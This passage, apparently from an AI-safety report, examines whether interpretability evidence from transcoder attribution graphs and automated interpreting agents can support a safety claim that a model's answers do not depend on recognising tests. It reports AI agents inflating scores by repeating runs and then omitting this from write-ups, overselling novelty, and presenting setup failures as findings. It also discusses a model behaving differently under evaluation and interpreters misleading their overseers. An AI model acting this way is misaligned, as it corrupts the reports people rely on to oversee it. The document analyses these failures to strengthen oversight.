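Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features and how much of errors. To compute them, researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so they sum to 1. If Â is the resulting matrix, then B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … adds up the influence along paths of every length.

All influence on the output t starts either at an input token or at an error node. The *replacement score* is the share that starts at the tokens:

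replacement = Σ B(t, token), summed over the input tokens.

The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from anything other than error nodes. The average gives more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

Completeness is usually the higher of the two scores. In a chain of five steps where errors supply 10% of the input at each step, completeness is 0.9, but only 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, of the influence on the output comes from the tokens.

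A third measure compares the outputs of the full replacement model and the original model, without using the graph. Ameisen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the two matched on about half of the prompts. They had kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the test was harder than ordinary text. Barez and colleagues were still quoting that figure in late 2026.

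More recent work has concentrated on the graph scores. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained four cross-layer transcoders on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base and scored each on the same 100 prompts. The transcoders differ in how they choose which features are active:

| Method of choosing | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
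| A threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| A fixed number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| One budget for all layers and a whole batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| One budget per token for all layers (Cross-Layer TopK) | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even with the best of these, about 38% of the influence on the output starts in error nodes. The table also shows a weakness of the replacement score. The JumpReLU transcoder reconstructs the MLPs worst but has the second-highest replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. With more active features, more of the influence can bypass the error nodes, whether or not the features are the right ones. A transcoder that reproduced every MLP output by the wrong means would have no errors and score 1 on both measures.

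### High agreement on narrow tasks

Some studies report agreement far above 50%. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen3 models of four sizes store and use facts about a user. Their replacement models chose the same next token as the originals on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts.

These prompts all stopped partway through a fixed format. In one of the three tasks, the next word had to be ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. Predicting such a word is much easier than continuing an arbitrary passage from the web. Mao and colleagues also describe a local replacement model with error terms, but do not state whether the agreement test included them. If it did, the error terms guaranteed near-perfect agreement. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to image generators, avoids this ambiguity by testing the full replacement model separately, with transcoders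 in place of all 32 MLPs at every step.

Mao and colleagues also infer too much from their 98.7% agreement figure. In the smallest Qwen3 model, they found no features with a detectable effect on extracting facts, and they argue that the high agreement rules out a poor transcoder as the reason. But a transcoder can produce the right word through a different computation and leave out the features that matter. The agent's report on M is the same kind of negative finding, so high agreement on the audited tasks would not rule out a poor transcoder there either.

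### A transcoder that memorised its data

To prove that a replacement uses the wrong mechanism, researchers need a model whose real mechanism they already know. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a layer that computes absolute values. For each number x in the input, two neurons compute

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these features.

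Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), turn up in 5% of the training data. The layer itself still handles each number separately and has no special response to p. But the transcoder learned a feature that responds to p as a whole and produces all of it at once:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b).

The transcoder learns this feature because of the sparsity penalty. The feature reduces the number of active features the transcoder needs on p from three, one for each 1, to one. Memorisation required both the repetition and the penalty, and became stronger as either increased.

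The output is correct on p itself, but the fault appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose λ = 1, b = 2, and no other feature is active on the first three numbers. Given (1, 1, 1), the feature produces (1, 1, 1). Given (0.9, 1, 1), the layer produces (0.9, 1, 1) but the feature produces (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because the feature ties together three numbers that the layer treats separately.

Audits could easily create this problem because they often reuse a template. If the template appears thousands of times in the transcoders' training data, a single feature might come to represent the whole template. The graph would then show one influence from the template when M is responding to several separate signs of a test.

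### A transcoder that skipped a step

Cross-layer transcoders can fail in another way, because their features write to later layers as well as their own. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer circuit by hand for the formula (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, and each input is +1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

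- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features produced the whole reconstruction by acting as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs that make the formula true and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. In the real circuit, the second layer computes the answer from e, f, g and h, and removing its neuron breaks the circuit. A separate transcoder for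 each layer, trained on the same data, learned that second step.

The training penalty encourages the shortcut because it increases with every active feature but very little with the number of layers a feature writes to. If a first-layer feature is already active, using it to supply the second layer's output adds almost nothing to the penalty, while activating a second-layer feature adds more. In the design of Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty does depend on how strongly a feature writes, but it uses the length of all the feature's output vectors concatenated into one. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features, each writing with strength 1 to one layer, would have lengths adding up to 4.

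This failure could produce the report the developer hopes for. Suppose invented file names activate a representation of tests in M, and that representation makes M write more careful code. A cross-layer transcoder might connect the file names directly to the careful code. The graph would then contain no test feature, so the agent would find none even if it searched the graph without error.

### Signs of the same failure in language models

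The evidence from language models is indirect because nobody knows their true circuits. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders spread them about evenly. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer features' contribution to the output came from the first two layers, whereas the per-layer features' contribution built up steadily through the model. Zhuo and colleagues found that their transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base also used more features in the earliest layers than the difficulty of those layers would suggest.

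Skipped steps would produce these patterns, but so would cross-layer transcoders working as intended. Many features persist unchanged through several layers, and these transcoders are designed to represent such a feature only once, where it first appears.

A sentence from the MIT software licence provides better evidence. Gemma 2 2B completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph includes features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new texts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. When Lange and colleagues suppressed them, Gemma predicted "selling" instead. The researchers got a similar result with a licence they had made up.

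The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and suggested that the model had memorised the sentence. Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer account could be right. But suppressing the verb features changed the behaviour of Gemma itself, even on text it could not have memorised, so the cross-layer graph probably left out a real part of Gemma's computation.

### Does a wrong mechanism matter if the outputs are right?

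One reply is that a replacement model's unfaithfulness matters only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Two programs can multiply by different methods and always give the same answers, so their users have no reason to care which one they run. Olah also worries mainly about new inputs, where a different mechanism may give different outputs.

The reply suggests testing the cross-layer transcoder on values absent from its training data, such as a = 1, b = −1, c = 0.75 and d = −0.75, for which the XOR circuit outputs 0.5. If the transcoder also output 0.5, and matched the circuit on many other unfamiliar inputs, its shortcut would be much less worrying.

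However, the developer can get M's answers from M itself and doesn't need a replacement model to predict them. The claim in the safety case is that M's answers do not *depend* on whether M represents a task as a test. This is a prediction about what would happen if someone changed that representation, and a replacement can get it wrong while matching M on every ordinary input. In the XOR circuit, removing the second-layer neuron changes the answer whenever the formula is true, but the cross-layer transcoder implies that nothing in the second layer affects the answer. Such a replacement may still be a useful simplification for other purposes, but it omits the step that the developer's claim is about.

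### Intervening on the original model

The most direct test is to change a feature's activity in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the graphs of 20 prompts, switching off each feature individually. They compared the feature's influence on later features in the graph with its measured effect in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put the effects in exactly the right order.

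A test of mechanistic faithfulness disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to effects a few layers away and a much worse one to effects further on.

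Some of this success is nearly guaranteed. With attention frozen, a direct edge from feature A to feature B represents a fixed linear effect, so changing A will almost always change B as predicted. It is more informative to check whether the change in B then affects C and the output as the graph predicts. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, often well beyond their normal activity, and used the layer where the effect was largest. This can confirm that a path exists, but it only coarsely measures how much the model normally relies on it.

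Such interventions are better at confirming a path than at ruling one out. The agent found no path from a test feature to M's answers, so the graph has no edge for the developer to test. The developer needs candidates from outside the transcoder, such as a direction found by probing M's raw activations.

### Comparing transcoders

A developer can also trace the same prompt with a different type of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues did this with the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer graph contained a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features in layer 1. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction. But per-layer transcoders did worse in another example, with a replacement score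 of 0.37 compared with 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder.

If two graphs explain the same answer in incompatible ways, at least one is wrong. Agreement between them is weaker evidence, because the transcoders may share a fault. Both types could memorise the same repeated template, and both leave the attention patterns unexplained.

Retraining a transcoder from a different random start is another useful check. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did this for one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Of about a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the second training run, and about half of those were near copies of single neurons in the MLP. If the agent's finding about M depends on features that don't recur, it may reflect the transcoder's training run more than it reflects M.

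### Matching the Jacobian

A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. It reveals the fault in Olah's example even where the outputs are correct. At p, each output of the real layer depends only on its own input, but each of the transcoder's first three outputs depends on all three inputs.

Olah therefore added a penalty to the transcoder's training for the squared difference between the two Jacobians,

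‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²,

which researchers can estimate cheaply by trying random directions. The memorised feature disappeared, though the features for the three numbers remained slightly distorted.

Olah presents this as a very preliminary result and describes two problems. A transcoder can artificially improve its Jacobian match by using features with large weights that are barely active, which add almost nothing to the sparsity penalty. Also, when each neuron serves several concepts, part of the true Jacobian is interference between those concepts. A transcoder should not copy that interference, so a perfect match is the wrong target. The method is also limited because it compares small changes within a layer, while M's answers depend on larger changes passing through many layers.

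The Jacobian can also be used to test finished transcoders, and the results so far are poor. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of the transcoders and those of the MLPs. Almost all of that similarity came from features that nearly copied single neurons, and the remaining features reached only about 0.05 on their own. Because of interference, 0.3 does not mean that 70% of the mechanism is wrong. But 0.05 is so low that a graph made mostly of the remaining features deserves little trust without further tests.

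Good reconstruction does not make up for this either. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a simpler replacement from the MLPs' own most active neurons, with a trained linear correction. It reconstructed the MLPs' outputs less accurately than transcoders did but came closer to the model's final predictions. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which uses an artificial model with known components, a transcoder had a reconstruction error of 0.01, but its features' output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, or an angle of about 45 degrees.

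### What the graphs leave out

Even a faithful set of transcoders would explain only the MLPs, leaving attention unexplained. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" influenced the output, but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active just after "(B)", but not to whatever identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

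M's answers could depend on tests in the same way. A representation of tests might make M attend more closely to a coding task's specification. The graph would show the specification influencing the code, which would not look suspicious. Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in both models when they compared the effects of disturbances, so that comparison could not detect an influence on attention either.

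The graphs also include only active features by default. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features in Haiku. To explain why the model answers, a researcher has to know which features were inactive and what suppressed them. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts and including features that are active on either one. For M, the engineers' existing pairs of coding tasks would work for this comparison.

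Some researchers try to avoid replacement models by splitting a model's own weights into parts that work separately, in both attention layers and MLPs. According to Shi and colleagues, the largest demonstration used a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters. A deliberate search still found combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal drastically changed the output.

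For now, the developer can check for influence through attention by running each intervention on M twice, once with the attention patterns frozen and once with M recomputing them. If removing a candidate test direction changes M's answers only when the patterns are recomputed, the influence passes through attention and the graphs omit it. If the answers stay the same in both runs, the developer has evidence for the claim that does not depend on the replacement model, although it covers only the directions the developer removed.

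## Doubts about the interpreting agent's own work

Even if every label were accurate and the graphs showed every influence in M, the developer would still depend on the agent link, the claim that the agent searched adequately and reported its findings correctly. An interpreting agent usually works in a loop. It observes something inside the model, forms a hypothesis, designs an experiment, runs the code and draws a conclusion, then starts again or writes a summary. Each stage can go wrong differently, and the error may not be apparent from the summary.

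### An agent tested on known circuits

A circuit is a set of components inside a model that together perform a task. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small transformers with known circuits. Other researchers had built each transformer from a short program, then retrained it to make it more realistic. The circuits have 163 components in total, all attention heads or MLPs.

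One of these models reads a sequence of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". An MLP in the first layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages those signals. The agent, called HyVE, gets the list of components and a few examples of the model's behaviour. It has to give every component one of five role tags ("indicator" is right for this MLP), describe what the component does, and work out the task as a whole. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

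| Model running the agent | Role tags correct | Description score (0 to 1) | Whole task correct | Code calls that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role-tag results are less impressive than they look, because an agent could score 64% by giving every component the more common tag for its type. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are "mappers", and 32 of the 43 attention heads are "aggregators". The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best agent scored little more than half the available marks on them.

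Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of them correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best description score on the small circuits, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. A good benchmark score may therefore be weak evidence of how well an agent will do on M.

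An agent running on a newer, stronger model, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, would probably score higher. But M is harder to interpret than the benchmark circuits, which had two components on average, and HyVE did not have to find those components.

### Observations and hypotheses

An agent can observe too little, for example by building graphs for only the shortest audited tasks and then reporting on all of them. Its evidence is then not what the report describes, which is an undermining defeater. Agents can also drift from their instructions during long projects, which *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists among five recurring failures of agents that spent six days on research questions from unpublished papers. The developer can remove the doubt about missing graphs by comparing the list of audited tasks with the graphs in the agent's files.

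The next doubt is whether the hypothesis follows from the observations. Khan and colleagues checked this by hand for 17 components, scoring each hypothesis 0, 1 or 2. The three stronger models averaged 1.94. Qwen-3-Coder averaged 1.41 because it often added details that its observations didn't support. The stronger models had most of their trouble later, when they tried to validate their hypotheses.

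A hypothesis can fit the observations and still be false, because a rival hypothesis may fit them equally well. For example, the feature labeled "numbered instructions" might instead represent tests. If the agent never considered the rival, its inference is undercut, even if its observations were careful.

### Experiments that cannot fail

In another of the small transformers, an MLP detects words that are common in spam. One agent guessed instead that this MLP combined information from earlier words. To check, it planned to disturb the MLP's output on spam words and see whether the model did worse. But according to HyVE's instructions to the agent, every listed component matters to the task, so disturbing the MLP should make the model do worse whether the MLP combines information from earlier words or detects spam words.

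The agent that studied the "x" detector designed a better experiment. It replaced the MLP's output at an "x" with its output at another letter, and then did the reverse. Each replacement had nearly the full effect on the model's answer (0.97 and 0.99 on a normalised scale), as the hypothesis predicted. This result would be unlikely if the MLP were doing something unrelated to "x".

Two people scored the agents' plans for the same 17 components, again out of 2. GPT-5.4 did best with 1.71, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1.41, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1.24 and Qwen-3-Coder with 0.71. So even the stronger models wrote many plans that tested only part of the hypothesis.

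For M, the agent might switch off a feature labeled "being evaluated" and report that the answers stayed the same. If that feature was inactive on those tasks, switching it off could not have changed anything, which undercuts the agent's conclusion. The developer can check for this by looking up how active the feature was.

An agent may also run no causal experiment. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 without HyVE's fixed stages. It intervened on the model in 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other four guessed the task from the examples without loading the model. It still identified the whole task about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did on the same circuits. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell that about half were reached without a causal experiment.

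### Code that runs but does the wrong thing

GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but only about half of its code calls ran. Agents confused array shapes, misused library functions and miscounted positions in the text because of the marker at its start. A crash leaves an error message, so these failures are easy to detect, and HyVE lets the agent try up to five times at each stage.

A miscounted position can also make the code change the wrong token without crashing. Such a bug matters more for a negative claim than a positive one. When an agent tries to show that a component does something, a broken intervention usually makes the expected effect disappear, so the agent has a reason to look for the bug. The claim about M is that test features have no effect on its answers, so a broken intervention produces the result that the agent and the developer hope for.

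As a positive control, the agent should run the same code on a feature that certainly affects the answer, such as one for the programming language the task asks for. If switching off that feature also changes nothing, the developer should not trust the negative result.

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by agents and 10 by people, and reran the code. More than 90% had at least one failure of reproducibility, and 80% had a failure of coherence, such as a conclusion that the results did not support. The first figure overstates the problem, because one failed check was enough to count and some failures were as minor as a missing software package. But one agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit when the rerun gave 0.72, because the agent had used only a subset of the examples. This mistake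 made the finding look weaker, but the same kind of mistake could as easily make a finding look stronger than it is.

### From results to a report

An agent can mistake a fault in its set-up for a discovery. The research group Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models. The agent set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The agent working on M could make a similar mistake if its graph-building tool failed on long tasks and returned empty graphs. An empty graph contains no test feature, so the agent might count the task as clear.

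HyVE's final summary can present unresolved hypotheses as findings. The agent tries at most three hypotheses for each component and, if none succeeds, keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. But the instructions for the summary state that all the components "have been validated", even when some have not. They also tell the agent to trust the examples over the mechanisms it found when the two conflict. This helps the agent name the task correctly, but the conflict is a sign that something in its account is wrong, and the summary can omit the conflict. Khan and colleagues themselves want failed and incomplete experiments to stay visible to human reviewers.

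Selective reporting is a more serious problem. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better training method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that both models struggled and began repeating nearly identical training runs, which would make a useless method look better by chance. The transcripts show that both models recognised this would inflate the scores. Claude Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

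The same behaviour would ruin a negative finding about M. Suppose a test feature does influence M's answers, and each search has an 80% chance of finding it. A single search misses the feature 20% of the time. If the agent runs five independent searches and reports only the cleanest, the chance that it reports nothing rises to

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Newer models also oversold their work on Epoch AI's task. GPT-6 Astra did not mention that it had based its method on an existing one, and Claude Fable 5.1 presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Running the agent on a newer model would therefore not remove the need to check its report.

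An interpreter can make all these mistakes without intending to deceive, but it may also have reason to mislead the people who rely on it.

### Why matching published findings proves little

Developers could test an interpreting agent by asking it to repeat work that human researchers have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, did this with six published circuits containing 143 components. Their agent used Claude Opus 4.1 and made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component. They compared it with the same model explaining each component in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results. The agent could choose its own experiments and revise its hypotheses, but it was not consistently better than the single-pass version.

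The extra experiments may have added little, or the score may have missed what they added because it compared only the final explanations. Haklay and colleagues favour the second explanation, noting that the agent often tested its ideas on new kinds of sentence. HyVE's results suggest that both are partly right. Removing the validation stage cut the share of tasks HyVE got right from 83% to 69% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4.

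The agent may also have known some of the answers already. One of the six circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about this circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the attention heads and their published functions. During its analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the circuit, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms. It had also made mistakes, so an imperfect score does not rule out memorisation.

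One test of how much the agent relied on memory mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones in increasing proportions. Accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled share exceeded 70%, and then fell sharply. The fall means that memory alone cannot explain the agent's success. The stable accuracy before it is harder to interpret, because the agent may have been relying on memory or may still have detected the pattern despite the scrambled results.

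The agent cannot remember the answer about M, because nobody has published one, but it can guess. For another of the circuits, Claude Opus 4.1 suggested an algorithm close to the published one without seeing any experiments. Tests on unpublished circuits, or on models in which researchers have planted a behaviour, reduce this problem.

Published answers can be wrong too. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label came from a study of one narrow task and may be more accurate there, but a scorer who treated it as correct could have marked a reasonable answer wrong.

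### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose another test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly affect the model. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it copies from there (OV). The researchers swap each set separately between two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

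dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV).

The agent has sorted the heads into groups whose members supposedly share a function. For each head, let a be its average distance from the rest of its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group. The silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), is close to 1 if the head clearly belongs in its group and negative if it fits better elsewhere.

Across five circuits, random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, and the human groups from the published papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's groups averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, which was better than random but usually worse than the human groups. The agent's results varied widely between runs. On one circuit it averaged −0.02, but its best run scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published grouping.

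This test checks whether the heads in a group are interchangeable, but not whether the agent described them correctly. For M, the method might support a claim that several components do the same job, but it could not show that none of them responds to tests. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to pick the most coherent of several runs. A developer who does this should keep the rejected runs, for the same reason that an agent should report all its searches.

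### Language models as judges

Most of these studies used language models to mark the agents' work. Khan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mark every description and kept the lower mark, partly because models tend to favour their own writing and both were also among the agents. The marks agreed well with those of two people, with a kappa of 0.76, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But these judges were given the correct description, and a judge of the report on M would have nothing to compare it with.

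Haklay and colleagues had GPT-5 match each explanation to one of the published descriptions. This is easy when there are few descriptions to choose from. One circuit had only two groups, so a random match would be right half the time. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized the circuit about Mary and John.

How well a judge assesses an agent's work depends heavily on what the judge can see. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies 45 patterns of failure in 800 runs by research agents. Many are not visible in the final report, such as claiming a result that the code did not produce or describing a method that the agent never ran. A judge that read only the transcript agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.53, while a judging agent that could also open the code, logs and data reached 0.75. Some of the gain may have come from the second judge's detailed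 marking scheme, which the first did not have.

Bai and colleagues found a larger difference. Their automated evaluator agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time when it could run the code, but only about 45% of the time when it could not run it or could read only the report. With full access, it found 67 of the 87 problems that people had found and 51 that they had missed. A language model can therefore usefully review the agent's work on M if it can rerun the experiments and is not the model that did them.

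### What the developer has to keep

The developer can remove doubts about the agent's work only if the evidence still exists. Bai and colleagues ask for the instructions given to the agent, its plan, code and data, a walkthrough of the code, and the report. For a negative finding like the one about M, the developer also needs the failed experiments and the abandoned hypotheses:

| Stage | Doubt | Kind | Records needed to remove it |
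|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | The agent examined only some of the audited tasks | Undermining | The list of tasks, every graph, and the complete output of the tools |
| Hypothesise | It ignored a rival explanation | Undercutting | Every hypothesis, with the reason for dropping each abandoned one |
| Design an experiment | The result would have been the same either way | Undercutting | The plan, saved before the experiment, including what result would have counted against the hypothesis |
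| Run code | The code changed nothing, or changed the wrong thing | Undermining | Code, data, software versions, error messages and the positive control |
| Conclude | The agent took a failed experiment for a negative result | Undercutting | The raw results of every experiment, including those that crashed |
| Summarise | It left out searches that found an influence | Undermining | A log of every run, which the agent cannot edit |

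Abandoned hypotheses deserve particular attention. The agent might have suspected that the feature labeled "numbered instructions" represents tests, and dropped the idea only because its code kept crashing. In the final report, that feature would look the same as one the agent had investigated and cleared.

The last row requires a log outside the agent's control. While building their evaluator, Bai and colleagues saw a risk that it would modify the files it was supposed to check, so they restricted its access and tracked every change.

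According to *Transect* (2026), an agent on a long research task may generate billions of tokens, make thousands of tool calls and pass work to hundreds of sub-agents, so nobody can read a complete record of its work. Ordinary software can check some things, such as whether every task has a graph and whether the number of searches in the report matches the log. For the rest, the developer will probably need another AI system to read the logs. That system's verdict is also a step performed by a machine, so people should check a random sample of its work against the original files.

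## How much a favourable AI finding should count as evidence

Suppose the developer keeps all these records, and neither the reviewing AI system nor the people who sample its work find a mistake. The agent's report that no test feature influenced M's answers then stands. But the agent will clear some models whose answers *did* depend on tests, just as a medical test misses some sick patients. How much the report should raise confidence in the claim depends on how often the agent would write the same thing about such a model.

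Call a report of no influence a clean report. Two rates determine what it is worth:

- P(E | C), the chance of a clean report E if the claim C is true.
- P(E | ¬C), the chance of a clean report if the claim is false. This is the agent's miss rate.

A clean report is evidence that a model is good only if the agent gives clean reports more often on good models than on bad ones. An agent that gives them on 95% of both provides no evidence either way. Many undercutting and undermining defeaters work by bringing the two rates closer together. For example, if a bug stops the agent's interventions from changing anything in M, a clean report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

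### Good's measure

To compare the two rates, Assurance 2.0 uses a measure that the statistician I. J. Good developed with Alan Turing while they were breaking codes in the Second World War:

Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)].

With logarithms to base 10, the measure is 0 if E is equally likely either way, 1 if E is ten times as likely when C is true, and negative if E counts against C. The ratio inside the logarithm is also the factor by which E changes the odds of C (the probability that C is true divided by the probability that it is false):

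odds after E = odds before E × P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C).

The prior is an assessor's probability that a claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, point out that a posterior can be high just because the prior was. They therefore want assessors to judge how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from its negation before estimating a posterior.

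Strong evidence can still leave a low posterior probability. In one medical example, a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by ten, so Good's measure is 1, yet the chance of disease is still only about 9%. People asked to estimate that chance say 85% on average. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that they are expressing how strong the evidence is instead. Safety cases are more exposed to the opposite mistake of treating a high posterior as a sign of strong evidence, when the evidence is weak and the posterior is high because everyone already expected the system to be safe.

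Good's measure also requires assessors to estimate P(E | ¬C), so they have to consider what they would see if the claim were false. Other measures, such as Keynes's log [P(C | E) / P(C)], don't require this. If an assessor's confidence in the claim rises from 50% to 90%, Keynes's measure gives 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". But 0.26 is close to the measure's maximum from a 50% prior, which is log 2, or 0.30. Good's measure gives 0.95 for the same change, because the odds have risen from 1 to 9.

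### A test that faulty software can pass

In their 2025 report on quantifying confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby work through a case of weak evidence with a high posterior. A team tests a program with an oracle derived from the program's specification. If the specification is wrong, the program and the oracle are both likely to be wrong too. They model this with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram in which each node is something uncertain and arrows show what it depends on. These are the inputs:

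| Node | Probability |
|---|---|
| The specification is correct | 99% |
| The specification is testable | 95% if it is correct, 20% if not |
| The system is correct | 99% if the specification is correct, 50% if not |
| The oracle is correct | 99% if the specification is correct and testable, 70% if it is correct but less testable, 1% or 2% if it is incorrect |
| A correct system passes | 100% with a correct oracle, 50% with a bad one |
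| An incorrect system passes | 5% with a correct oracle, 30% with a bad one |

A specification is "testable" if tests derived from it are likely to reveal whether it is correct. The next table compares accepting any specification with accepting only testable ones. Good's measure and the last row follow from the published pass rates.

| Result | Any specification | Testable specification |
|---|---|---|
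| A correct system passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| An incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Good's measure | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| The system is correct, given a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| The system is correct, given a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% |
| The system is correct, given a pass and a 50% prior | 75% | 88% |

Most of the confidence in the 99.49% posterior was there before testing, so the posterior alone is a poor guide to how conclusive the tests were. The prior was 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50, or about 98.5%, which is odds of 66 to 1. Passing the tests multiplied those odds by only three, because one incorrect system in three also passes. The prior is so strong that even a system that fails is more likely to be correct than not. An assessor who started at 50% and accepted the same pass rates would reach only 75%.

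Requiring a testable specification makes a bad oracle less likely, which cuts the false-pass rate to 13.33%. A pass then raises a 50% prior to 88%. The same improvement looks trivial in the posteriors, which rise only from 99.49% to 99.85%.

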